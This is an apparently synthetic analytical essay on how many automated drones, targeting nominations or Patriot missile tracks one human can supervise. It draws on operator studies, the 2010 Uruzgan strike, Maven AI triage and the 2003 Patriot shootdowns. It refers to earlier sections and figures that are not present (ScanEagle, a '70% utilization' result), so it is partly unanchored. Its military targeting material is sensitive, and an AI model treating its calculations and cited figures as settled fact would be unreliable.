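Experienced operators can supervise many more than four aircraft if they only have to check them. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* (Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues, 2016) describes four studies with experienced military operators in a simulated control room. The researchers changed the displays and software as they found problems.

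In the first study, five operators with four to seven years' experience checked the health and position of several drones. They began with five drones, a screen that showed one at a time, and a paper checklist of acceptable values. Each drone took five minutes to check, so a full round took about 25. Operators needed an average of three minutes to notice that a drone had left its route and 13 minutes to find the source of a fault. They found the work exhausting within an hour and could not imagine adding a sixth drone.

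Better displays made a large difference. When the researchers showed all the drones together on the screen and marked abnormal values, checking a drone took two minutes and operators detected most faults early, after five seconds on average. These results held with ten drones. They then gave each drone a single status icon on a map and added an alert for leaving the route, and operators managed 15 to 17 drones.

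The next version added graphs of each drone's recent readings, which let operators find the source of a fault within five minutes in 95% of cases. However, they could supervise only about ten drones because diagnosis took more of their attention. The figure of 15 therefore applies to noticing a fault without diagnosing it. The same five operators tested every version in turn, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

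Controlling the drones' cameras was much harder. In the second study, ten operators followed a car through a city with either one drone or a linked pair. With the pair, they steered one camera at a time while the other drone positioned itself automatically. Many used one camera for a wide view and the other for a close-up. Operators kept the car in view and locked on 42% of the time with the pair, compared with 31% with one drone. The second drone made this task easier because both drones were following the same car and software controlled one of them.

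Three drones on separate jobs were too many for the same ten operators, who had to guard a building with several entrances, follow any suspicious car that left it, and search a shoreline. Each scenario lasted four minutes and contained eight events, none of them at the same time. Seven operators gave up before the end, and the other three had only some success.

### One operator against a team

In the third study, Porat and colleagues compared one operator with a team that had one person per drone. Everyone watched a building, reported the vehicles that entered or left, and tracked the suspicious ones. The single operator had a set of tools that the teams did not. One moved the camera automatically along a path or through a list of points that the operator had marked. Another linked two drones, as in the car-following test, and a third let the operator steer a drone by pointing its camera.

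| | Team of two, two drones | One operator, two drones | One operator with tools, two drones | Team of three, three drones | One operator with tools, three drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed exits | 2% | 2% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed entrances | 3% | 4% | 3% | 1% | 3% |
| Missed suspicious vehicles | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Repeat reports of one vehicle | 15% | 5% | 5% | 25% | 8% |
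| Minutes for the mission to settle | 10 | 6 | 2 | 13 | 3.5 |

With two drones, one operator using the tools spotted vehicles about as well as the team did and was better at avoiding repeat reports. The team members described the mission as calm, even boring, while the single operator found it challenging but not overloading.

With three drones, the team did significantly better overall, although it still produced more repeat reports and took longer to settle. The single operator missed vehicles no more often than with two drones, but the three-person team missed fewer than the two-person team had. Different people took part in the two comparisons, so small differences between them could be chance. These figures show that three people can do a somewhat better job than one, not that one operator's performance breaks down at three drones. A commander who is short of staff might accept a 3%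 miss rate to free two operators for other work.

Single operators could not cope with four drones. They felt lost among the four video feeds, and some ignored one of the drones. The team of four also struggled, talking constantly and reporting the same vehicles many times. Porat and colleagues found this condition difficult to analyse, so it does not clearly show that the team did better, but they concluded that one operator could not control more than three drones, even with the tools.

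A team needs time to divide the work and talk about it. One person avoids this delay when the cameras cover the same area, since a car that leaves one picture soon appears in another. When the views are unrelated, a team has the advantage because a single operator has to remember several separate situations. Porat and colleagues therefore recommend that each operator normally supervise two drones, or three when necessary, but they would allow up to six if the areas are related.

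Their last study, on ground robots, shows how much the mix of tasks matters. An operator who drove one robot along a border fence while watching for hazards missed 5% of the hazards on the fence and took nine seconds to identify one. When the same operators only watched, each could follow the cameras of five robots while missing 3% and taking 4.5 seconds. Only three operators took part.

### Why routine flight scales and emergencies do not

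A drone on a planned route adds little work for its operator, and software can do most of that work. Software can check a hundred temperature readings as reliably as ten and alert the operator when one is too high. Diagnosing the fault or deciding whether a car is suspicious still needs a person, who can give full attention to only one such problem at a time.

Some made-up numbers show what follows from this. Suppose each of $n$ drones needs its operator $\lambda$ times an hour, at random, and each occasion lasts $d$ hours. As long as the operator is free most of the time, the number of times per hour that a new problem arrives during an existing one is roughly

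$$n(n-1)\lambda^2 d$$

If four drones in transit each have a problem once in 100 hours, and each problem takes ten minutes to solve, two problems will overlap about once in 5,000 hours. If the same drones are over a town, and each finds something every hour that needs ten minutes of attention, the operator will face an overlap about twice an hour. Going from four drones to eight doubles routine checking but makes overlaps almost five times as common.

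This explains why one pilot could plausibly manage several Predators in transit but not over their targets. It also helps explain why operators gave up on the three-drone mission even though no two events began together. The task of following a suspicious car continues after the event that started it, so $d$ is long, and the operator still has to watch a building and a shoreline.

The formula, like the earlier count of pairs, assumes that problems are independent. It also treats an overlap only as a delay. The ScanEagle operators showed that an overlap can cause new problems, because someone absorbed in one emergency may let another aircraft drift into a collision.

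Researchers at NASA's Langley Research Center heard similar concerns from operators in a civil aviation project. When shown static mock-ups of a display with ten vehicles, the operators objected to the amount of information and expected their attention to suffer. According to Aerospace America, the researchers believed that going from four vehicles to ten would "fundamentally change the task". Operators also said they would need automation for routine work so that they could deal with emergencies, which the researchers took to mean that people could focus on only one issue at a time. One consultant who attended the presentation took it as evidence for a practical limit of four, but static mock-ups can't establish a limit because they don't measure how many aircraft an operator would lose. The research company Aptima (2025) has a NASA contract to help develop a framework for setting the ratio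 of operators to aircraft.

### Would a better control station solve it?

Supporters of one-to-many control can reply that manufacturers designed older control stations for one aircraft, so operators were struggling with the equipment as much as with the number of drones. This is clearly true in part, because the operators who could barely supervise five drones with a paper checklist later managed three times as many without any change to the drones.

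In *Using Interference Models to Predict Performance in a Multiple-Task UAV Environment*, Wickens, Dixon and Chang (2003) had 24 pilots fly one or two simulated drones with an ordinary display, with some information presented as sound, or with software that kept the drones on their flight paths. The pilots had to reach set points and report on them, look for other targets on the way, and watch for system failures. Adding a second drone made performance worse on all three tasks. Sound and automation both reduced the drop in performance, and sound was especially useful for system failures because pilots could hear an alert while looking at something else.

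A display that adapts to the operator may also help, though perhaps not by much. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2019) tested one in *Adaptive ground control system of multiple-UAV operators in a simulated environment*. They reported lower workload, based on pupil size and gaze, but average mission success rose only from 88.4 to 90.4.

Outdated control stations could explain many of the faults that ScanEagle operators missed, since a clear alert can cut detection time from minutes to seconds. They could also explain some wrong diagnoses, because graphs of recent readings helped operators in the health-monitoring study find the causes of faults faster. The NASA researchers thought that ten vehicles would probably require a new interface, so their result is not evidence that operators would fail with a station designed for ten.

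Poor displays explain tunnel vision less convincingly. An alarm can alert the operator to trouble with a second aircraft, but the operator must still decide whether to abandon the first. Poor displays also don't explain why the single operators in the team comparison got lost with four drones, since those operators had tools that the researchers had built for controlling several at once. The Predator station also fits this explanation poorly, because the Air Force designed it for four aircraft and still did not make four-aircraft flying routine.

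More autonomy in the aircraft could spare operators from handling emergencies, which a better display can't do. The U.S. Air Force's 2014 plan describes future drones that diagnose their own faults and carry out the emergency checklist themselves when the link to the pilot is down. If four ScanEagles could do that, their operator might receive reports from them instead of having to handle four emergencies. The Air Force said at the time that this needed more autonomy than was available, and the operators in the 2021 study still had to handle the emergencies themselves.

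Even when an aircraft handles its own faults, its crew must interpret the video and answer everyone who asks about it. In Afghanistan in 2010, video and chat messages overloaded a Predator crew that was flying only one aircraft.

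## The Uruzgan air strike of 2010 and the overload of information

On 21 February 2010, US helicopters attacked three vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, after a Predator crew in Nevada had watched them for more than three hours. The people inside were civilians, and up to 23 of them died. The crew was controlling only one aircraft, so the mistake did not come from supervising too many, but it may have come from having too much information.

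### Who watched and who talked to whom

The raid began at 0245, when three Chinook helicopters took off with a 12-member US Special Forces team, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). The team and its Afghan partners went to search the village of Khod. Before dawn, aircraft spotted two SUVs and a pickup truck about three and a half miles away and apparently closing in, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*. A gunship helped track the vehicles until it ran low on fuel at 0534, leaving the Predator to watch them alone.

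Major General Timothy McHale led the US military's investigation. *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the crew's radio calls and cockpit conversations, which the Los Angeles Times obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, by the geographer Derek Gregory (Geographical Imaginations), reconstructs the hours before the strike from the transcript and McHale's interviews.

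The Predator's pilot, its sensor operator and a mission intelligence coordinator worked at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada. Analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video from the drone, as did staff at Special Forces headquarters in Kandahar and Bagram, Afghanistan. In Khod, the captain commanding the raid received the crew's reports through an air controller, who spoke to the pilot by radio. The screeners had no link to the air controller. They typed messages to the crew, the coordinator read them aloud, and the pilot chose what to pass on to the controller.

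The crew had five streams of information to follow:

- video of three vehicles and dozens of people, in infrared and later in colour
- radio calls with the air controller and other aircraft
- text chat with the screeners and with headquarters in Afghanistan
- intelligence from intercepted Taliban conversations, which the air controller relayed by radio
- the crew's own conversation over the intercom

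The pilot also had to fly the aircraft, and the crew had to work out where each road led. In Florida, the officer in charge doubled the staff in every position to follow so many people and vehicles. One aircraft can therefore occupy far more people than its crew. The extra screeners could study the picture more closely, but they could not widen the camera's narrow view or give the crew more time to read their messages.

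### How the reports of children changed

The screeners first reported a child at 0536. The sensor operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the screeners were quicker to report children than rifles. The crew's radio calls did not always match what the screeners had written:

| Time | What the screeners reported | What the pilot told the air controller |
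|---|---|---|
| 0536–0538 | One child near an SUV, then two children | Two "possible children" |
| 0710 | The vehicles seem to be leaving and are too far away to be flanking the team | Nothing |
| After 0730 | 21 military-age males, no females, two possible children | The same, followed by an estimate of "early teens" |
| Soon afterwards | One adolescent | One adolescent |

The word "possible" is weaker evidence against the crew than it seems, because the pilot told McHale that he used it when the crew was unsure of a screener's identification, and he also described a rifle as only possible. An intelligence sergeant read the early chat messages to McHale without that qualifier, but later said that all the identifications before the strike had been only possible ones. The estimate of "early teens" is harder to defend, because the crew gave it without asking the screeners. The air controller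 replied that a 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon was just as dangerous.

At 0540, the screeners reported that a man had helped a child into an SUV. The crew then saw what it thought was a scuffle in the pickup and told the air controller that the men might be using human shields. This interpretation made the child's presence compatible with an attack, but nobody had asked the screeners about the scuffle.

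The screeners also made mistakes, such as reporting no females when women were travelling in the vehicles. Passing on every message word for word would have given the captain better information, but it would not have told him who was in the convoy.

### The decision to fire

Shortly before 0655, two F-15 jets flew over and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The air controller thought the vehicles might be trying to flank the team or avoid contact, and the pilot said the crew could not yet tell. Two minutes later, the screeners said the vehicles seemed to be leaving, but the pilot never told the air controller this.

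Officers at Kandahar and Bagram drew opposite conclusions from the same video. At Kandahar, a military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, asked for the distance between the convoy and the team, which was 12.8 km. He saw no hostile act or intent and advised a show of force instead of an air strike. The staff agreed to have Apache helicopters stop the vehicles so that troops could search them. At Bagram, Colonel Gus Benton believed the convoy was still approaching the team and telephoned Kandahar at 0820 to press for a strike. He later admitted he had not looked at a map and had missed the direction symbol on the video.

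The captain in Khod did not know about Kandahar's plan. His troops had detained 70 men for questioning, and he was following intercepted conversations about fighters gathering. He also heard from checkpoints that women and children were leaving nearby villages, which he took as a sign of an impending attack. He concluded that the vehicles were about to complete an encirclement and used his authority to clear the helicopters to fire. He said he had reported this to Kandahar beforehand, but McHale's team could not confirm it because their transcripts of his reports ended at 0650.

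Headquarters in Kandahar could not easily reach the captain either. His satellite equipment was probably off to save batteries, so headquarters had to send a chat message to the Predator crew. The pilot then had to radio the air controller, who would ask the captain to switch on a satellite phone. So the crew in Nevada was also relaying messages between two groups in Afghanistan.

The helicopters fired missiles and rockets into the convoy, according to CTV News' *U.S. drone crew blamed in Afghan civilian deaths*. Their crews had heard about at least three weapons and 21 military-age males but not about any adolescents or children, according to an unattributed account on a blog, Dead Wild Roses' *5000 dollars and one goat* (2015). McHale's team put the vehicles 5.5 km from Khod when aircraft first saw them and about 15 km away when the helicopters hit them. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S.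 releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 killed and 12 injured. The antiwar writer Swanson says survivors put the number of dead at 23 and the US military put it at 15 or 16.

### How true reports can produce a false picture

Many of the individual reports were true. The vehicles drove towards Khod at first, and intercepted conversations mentioned fighters gathering. The mistake was treating these as parts of the same attack.

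Divided attention made this harder to notice. Between 0534 and 0540, the screeners sent at least five messages. In the same six minutes, the gunship left, the air controller explained the captain's plan, and the crew searched the video for a rifle and a child. Someone that busy has little time to compare a new message with the earlier ones.

Radio calls have to be short, so the pilot also had to summarize. An accurate summary can still omit who made an observation or how certain they were. At 0719, for example, the coordinator suggested over the intercom that the men might have called off their attack, but did not tell the pilot that the screeners, analysts who had been tracking the convoy on a map, also thought the vehicles were leaving.

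The third problem was early commitment to one explanation. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, helps to show what this does. If A means that the people are attackers, C that they are civilians, and E is a new observation, then

$$\frac{P(A\mid E)}{P(C\mid E)} = \frac{P(A)}{P(C)} \times \frac{P(E\mid A)}{P(E\mid C)}$$

Suppose attackers and civilians seem equally likely at first, and a watcher is three times as likely to see a rifle among attackers as among civilians. One sighting raises the odds to three to one, a 75% chance of attackers. A second, independent sighting raises them to nine to one, or 90%. But the crew and the screeners were studying the same poor video, so their agreement was much weaker evidence than an independent sighting. The pilot nevertheless took it as confirmation. Rifles were also weak evidence because, as Cowan told McHale,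 everybody in the country had a weapon.

By the same rule, opposite observations cannot both be evidence of an attack. If attackers are more likely than civilians to drive towards Khod, they must be less likely than civilians to drive somewhere else. Yet the crew saw a threat when the vehicles approached and suspected a flanking move when they turned away. When no rifles were visible, the crew assumed the men had left them in the vehicles. When people interpret evidence this way, more evidence makes them more confident but not more accurate.

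### Overload or bad reporting?

In January 2011, military officials quoted by the New York Times blamed information overload for the strike. ClearanceJobs' *Data overload bogging down military* (2011) repeats their explanation, including the view that slower, more deliberate thought could have prevented the deaths. (It wrongly says that a drone operator carried out the attack; the helicopters did.) US drones recorded 24 years' worth of video in 2009, according to Defense Industry Daily. Popular Science's *Can Technology Save the Military From a Data Deluge?* reports that Lieutenant General David Deptula, who had run Air Force intelligence, warned that the services could "drown in the data".

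McHale put more blame on people. He called the Predator crew's reporting "inaccurate and unprofessional" and said it deprived the captain of vital information, according to Salon's *American drones at fault in killing of Afghan innocents* (2010). He also found that poorly functioning command posts failed to give the captain evidence that the vehicles were not a threat. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded NATO forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two more. The U.S. Air Force (2010) summarized McHale's findings as faults in communication, information exchange, experience and decision-making, on the ground and in the air.

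The transcript and interviews support McHale's explanation more strongly than overload. The coordinator read the reports of children aloud and the others disputed them, whereas the crew would be expected to miss those reports if overload had been the main problem. The crew also answered the screeners' messages about the convoy leaving, so it had seen them. At around 0730 the vehicles stopped for at least half an hour for repairs, which gave everyone time to think. The crew spent part of that time speculating about where the men might have hidden a mortar.

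Overload still matters, particularly for the captain, who had to run a search, protect his troops and interpret reports from several directions. He relied on the crew because he could not check everything himself. Overload may also have encouraged the crew to settle on one explanation early, since a simple explanation makes a stream of messages easier to sort. But nobody measured the crew's workload, so the claim that the crew had more information than it could handle is an inference.

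Holder (2022) argues instead in *Compliance trap* that the people involved had already decided on a strike and were looking for information that satisfied the rules for one. He says nobody considered whether the occupants might not be insurgents. This explanation fits the crew better than it fits Cowan, who looked at the same video and told his commander that there were not enough grounds to attack. Holder acknowledges that a single case cannot show how common this behaviour is. If he is right about the crew, better filtering would not have helped much, because they would have interpreted the filtered information the same way.

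Information also failed to reach the people who needed it in a later strike in Helmand province, where a missile killed two Americans. The people involved worked at four sites and included an analyst in Indiana and a coordinator in California, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan*. The Press Herald reported that the analyst and others debated over chat which way some gunfire was going, but the pilot did not know about the analyst's doubts and the analyst could not hear that a strike was imminent. A shared record of everyone's assessments might have helped.

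### Letting software watch the video

In machine triage, software searches incoming data and flags the parts that a person should look at. An analyst might watch twelve short clips in which the software has detected a vehicle instead of ten hours of mostly empty road. The analyst probably never sees what the software missed.

The US military's main example is Maven. Breaking Defense (2025) distinguishes two systems with that name. NGA Maven, named after the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, analyses imagery. The Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built, combines satellite intelligence, reports from friendly units, social media posts and other sources. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* describes how the software detects people, vehicles and equipment in video, images, radar and radio signals, classifies them and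 marks their locations. It can then nominate targets for attack, and another tool recommends a weapon for each.

The best-known staffing claim is that 20 people at Fort Bragg used Maven to match or exceed a targeting cell of 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. Breaking Defense reported this in May 2025 as an example of the military's experience with Maven. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance says the comparison comes from exercises. The 2003 cell was working in a war, where targets hide and mistakes kill people, so we can't conclude from the figures that 20 people could do the same job as well. But the figures do make it plausible that the software removes a lot of routine work.

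Combat use gives a better idea of volume. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 war with Iran, which the think tank calls ten times what was possible before. Even if the count is right, it does not show how many people were involved or how many of the targets were correct. Officials at the geospatial agency have claimed as many as 5,000 targets a day since the military added large language models to Maven, according to Hvylya's *From 100 to 5,000 targets a day*, a second-hand account of a book excerpt in WIRED. That figure may be the system's capacity rather than the number of targets forces have hit.

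The available error figures are much weaker. "The world this wiki", a set of online notes, gives success rates of 70% for models in Afghanistan and 30% in the Philippines, where the background was jungle instead of dust. It also mentions about ten incorrect detections per square kilometre in Ukraine. It does not explain how the figures were measured or what counted as a success. Newer models may do better.

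If those numbers were right, software searching 100 square kilometres that contained 100 enemy vehicles would find 70% of them and make ten false detections per square kilometre. It would produce 70 correct flags and 1,000 wrong ones, so only about one flag in fifteen would be right. The software would not alert reviewers to the other 30 vehicles. A detection rate alone is therefore not enough to judge a triage system, and someone has to check what it flags.

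### How many targets can one person approve?

Triage moves the limit from watching to approving when the software produces possible targets faster than people can judge them. With $k$ people checking $R$ nominations an hour, each nomination can have at most

$$t = \frac{3600k}{R}$$

seconds of one person's time. Sandboxx reports that Maven can nominate up to 1,000 targets an hour. If all 20 people in the Fort Bragg cell did nothing but check them, each nomination would get 72 seconds. Keeping the checkers below the 70% utilization threshold from the missile research would reduce that to 50 seconds.

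One senior targeting officer estimated that an analyst could process about 80 potential targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 under the old system, according to *Project Maven*, a personal web page. These figures were not measured, and "process" does not necessarily mean approve, since an analyst might reject most of the targets or pass them to someone else. No one seems to have published a measurement of how many strikes each person approves per hour with Maven, or how often those approvals are wrong.

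The number of people needed depends heavily on how long each judgment takes:

| Time spent on each nomination | People needed for 1,000 an hour |
|---|---|
| 45 seconds (80 an hour) | 13 |
| 2 minutes (30 an hour) | 34 |
| 20 minutes (3 an hour) | 334 |

Cowan had been in the operations centre for roughly 20 minutes when Benton telephoned. He had read the messages, watched the video and asked how far away the convoy was, and others were still helping him. Few nominations need that much work. An analyst can reject an obvious false detection in seconds, and officers may have studied a fixed missile site for months before a war. But a small share of difficult cases can take up most of the time. If 50 of the 1,000 nominations needed 20 minutes each and the rest needed 45 seconds each, the 50 would take about 17 hours and the other 950 about 12.

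Adding approvers uses up some of the staff that triage saved. It is easier to rush each judgment instead, as the operator in the valley could have done, because the number of approved targets then keeps rising. Training does not remove this problem. *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*, from the U.S. Army, describes work on a standardized eight-hour course for operators. Eight hours may be enough to learn the software, but probably not to learn how to judge an ambiguous convoy.

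Maven might have prevented some of the mistakes in Uruzgan. Software that tracked the convoy on a shared map would have made it harder for Benton to believe the convoy was getting closer. If the captain could have read the screeners' messages himself, he would not have depended on the crew's summaries. It is less clear that software could have recognized children in video that Cowan called "fairly poor", or that anyone would have believed the software if it had.

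Everyone already knew the vehicles were there, so software that only detected them could not have settled whether they were attacking or leaving. In 45 seconds, a person can check whether an object looks like a truck but would have trouble finding out why it has changed direction. Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003 had even less time, and they had reason to think the object on their screen was coming for them.

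## Patriot crews in 2003 and decisions made under threat

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen. Patriot is an Army air-defence system in which a control station receives radar data and commands several missile launchers. The crews had very little time, almost nothing to check the software against, and reason to believe that the missile on their screen was heading for them. Each crew was supervising only one battery, so the mistakes were not caused by having too many systems to supervise.

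### What Patriot did without its crew

Patriot's radar detects an object, and its software tracks the object and classifies it from its flight profile and other signs. The crew is supposed to add information the radar can't provide, such as where friendly aircraft are flying, and then apply the rules of engagement.

John Hawley is an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who has worked on air-defence systems for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) explains how the operator's role in firing depends on the mode. In semi-automatic mode (management by consent), Patriot cannot fire until an operator authorises it. In automatic mode (management by exception), it fires unless an operator stops it. The operator can also abort a missile in flight.

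Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Firing at the wrong object was an acceptable risk in a nuclear war. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are harder to tell apart. Early studies that Hawley worked on found Patriot's software too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode.

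In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complicated for a person to direct step by step. The Army came out of the war with great confidence in automatic mode, despite anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. Hawley's main criticism is that once the mode is on, there are few points at which an operator can influence what the software does.

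### The loss of the Tornado

At 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. As the second Tornado began its descent, the crew's display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars such as Patriot's, coming directly towards them. The crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They fired, killing the Tornado's pilot and navigator instantly.

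The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF Board of Inquiry, explains why the Patriot software wrongly classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile. The software's criteria for these missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended to land. The Board thought the criteria should have matched the threat from Iraq much more closely.

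The battery should have been able to discover the mistake with an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, a coded signal that a transponder on the aircraft answers. Coalition aircraft used an encrypted code, Mode 4, and an unencrypted one, Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. There is no firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The battery couldn't try Mode 1 because it had not loaded the codes.

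The crew also had little outside information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The Board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that it fired by itself. The Board thought a wider view of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

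The Board estimated that the crew had about a minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, but in passing, in a discussion of ballistic missiles. The Board's estimate is probably better because it had witness statements and the aircraft's data recorder. The two estimates may also have different starting points.

The Board concluded that waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because its flight path was about to change and the software would then have reclassified it. But the crew had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and included little on spotting false alarms.

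The battery's main job was to protect ground troops from missiles, but the rules also let it fire to defend itself. US Central Command found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense", within the rules and without negligence, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The Board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted the rules among the causes, because they did not stop a crew from firing at a misclassified friendly aircraft. Self-defence rules normally assume that the defender knows there is an attack, but this crew knew only that the software had classified something as an attack.

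### The loss of the F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders had Patriot batteries keep their launchers on standby so that people could check a target again before firing. The software could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, a Patriot battery mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for an incoming missile and reported it to its battalion's command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, also mistook the jet for a missile and decided that it and the unit it was defending were the target. The reports made everyone "increasingly confident" that the missile was real, according to a Central Command summary quoted in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Patriot destroyed the jet, which had been near Karbala, in central Iraq, on its way back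 to its carrier, and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Accounts differ on how the shot came about. According to Central Command's summary, the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley writes that the officer in charge ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know this would happen or forgot in the rush.

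Central Command and Hawley also disagree about what the radar detected. Central Command described operators who mistook an aircraft for a missile. Hawley describes a false track caused by electromagnetic interference, with no object there. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for a ballistic missile, found the F/A-18. Hawley's version is worth taking seriously because his team read documents from the official investigations. Central Command's summary didn't explain how the operators made that mistake.

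In either account, three groups of people agreed about the F/A-18, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was nearly alone. If interference or the same classification software misled all three groups, their agreement was little stronger evidence than a single report. The same was true of the agreement between the Predator crew and the screeners in the Uruzgan case.

### What the investigators found

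The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended. Eight engagements succeeded and the ninth probably did, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths.

The panel also identified three weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. Mode 4 identification performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Air-defence systems did not share information as well as people assumed, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operating procedures suited heavy missile attacks, but the war involved only nine missile engagements and some 41,000 coalition flights, which the panel called a 4,000-to-1 ratio of friendly to enemy.

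That ratio makes even a very accurate system dangerous. Two mistaken shots in 41,000 flights is one for every 20,500, yet those two mistakes were 18% of the 11 engagements US Patriot units made in the whole war. A crew that had watched the software correctly ignore thousands of aircraft would have good reason to trust it. But they needed to know how often it was right when it reported a threat, and almost nobody had enough experience of that to judge.

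Hawley's investigation of the two accidents began in 2004 with an email from Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre. Vane wanted to know how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Such an operator would be busy for 0.07% of the day, far below the 70% utilization limit from the missile research, so applying that limit would reveal no problem.

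Hawley's team spent the summer and autumn of 2004 reading investigation documents, interviewing people and watching Patriot crews train. It blamed the accidents mainly on decisions that others had made years earlier. Engineers had automated whatever they could and left operators to handle the rest, without testing whether people could do that. Trials had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but operators' training did not cover these errors. The Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. Its own board of inquiry criticised a reliance on "rote drills" and called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training.

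Hawley describes the result as automation bias. Although the term usually suggests a personal failing, the Army had taught these crews to trust the system without question, so hesitating would have gone against their training.

Lapsed attention is a weaker explanation than Vane's email suggests. Neither crew seems to have missed anything on the screen, and both reacted fast. Long monitoring may already have left operators without an up-to-date sense of what was flying around them. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005), in *The Human Side of Automation*, point out that supervisors still have to maintain that awareness even though software has taken over most of the work that used to provide it. Nobody measured that awareness in the 2003 crews, so how much of it had lapsed is guesswork.

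Hawley had a stake in these conclusions. He had warned about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper and was still writing about the subject in *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994), so he might naturally see the accidents as proof that he was right. But the Defense Science Board also found that crews had been too ready to rely on the software, and it called for more operator control.

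### Was anyone really in control?

Hawley argues that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Pentagon required "positive human control" of such weapons but did not clearly define it. Hawley says developers treated the requirement as met if there was a "warm body" at the console.

A stronger version of the argument applies even to well-trained crews. Human approval improves decisions only if people reject false targets at a higher rate than real ones, and to do that they need evidence the software hasn't already used. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the symbol on the display, which came from the software, and the missing IFF reply, which the software had already used to classify the track. They could not see the aircraft or directly contact anyone who knew its route. If a crew in that position approves every threat it sees, the outcome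 is the same as if the system had fired without them, except that the crew can be blamed for it.

This problem is worse when operators believe they are under attack. An operator who wrongly approves a strike on a distant truck is in no danger. A Patriot crew that wrongly doubts the software may be killed within a minute, so the safest choice for them personally is to accept its advice. They can accept or reject the advice without working out whether it is good.

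The argument is convincing about the evidence the crew had, but it goes too far if it means that nothing they did could have changed the outcome. The crew could not have identified the Tornado by looking harder at the symbol, but a crew that knew how false alarms behave might have held fire for a few more seconds to see if the track changed. In the F/A-18 case, the Army's board thought there had been enough information to abort the missile after launch and recommended a reprimand for the officer in charge. Hawley calls that hindsight bias, and Central Command eventually said no disciplinary action was warranted. In both accidents, people could have intervened, but only if they already suspected that the software was wrong.

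### When it is right to fire

The most serious reply is that hesitating can also get people killed. If the symbol had been a real anti-radiation missile and the crew had hesitated, they might have died and left the troops they were protecting exposed to ballistic missiles.

Let $p$ be the probability that the track is a real missile, $M$ the harm from failing to fire at a real one and $F$ the harm from firing at a friendly aircraft. Firing does less harm on average when

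$$p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

Suppose losing the battery would be five times as bad as shooting down a friendly aircraft. The crew should then fire if the chance that the missile is real is greater than one in six, or about 17%. This means a crew under threat can be right to fire even when it is probably mistaken.

The argument therefore depends on $p$, which differed between the two accidents. US units fired at ten supposed ballistic missiles, and nine were real, so a crew that routinely doubted such warnings would have let missiles through. The only supposed anti-radiation missile they fired at was the Tornado. *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*, in Arms Control Today, reports that Central Command's list of the weapons Iraq had launched at coalition forces and Kuwait included ballistic missiles, rockets and one cruise missile, but no anti-radiation missiles.

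A rough calculation shows how little the missing IFF reply proved. Assume, generously, that Iraq had as many anti-radiation missiles in the air as ballistic ones, so that friendly flights outnumbered them by 4,000 to 1. If just one friendly transponder in a hundred failed, there would still be 40 silent friendly aircraft for every missile. Now add the flight profile:

| How much likelier a missile is than a friendly aircraft to match the profile | Chance that a silent, matching track is a missile |
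|---|---|
| 5 times (broad criteria) | 11% |
| 100 times (narrow criteria) | 71% |

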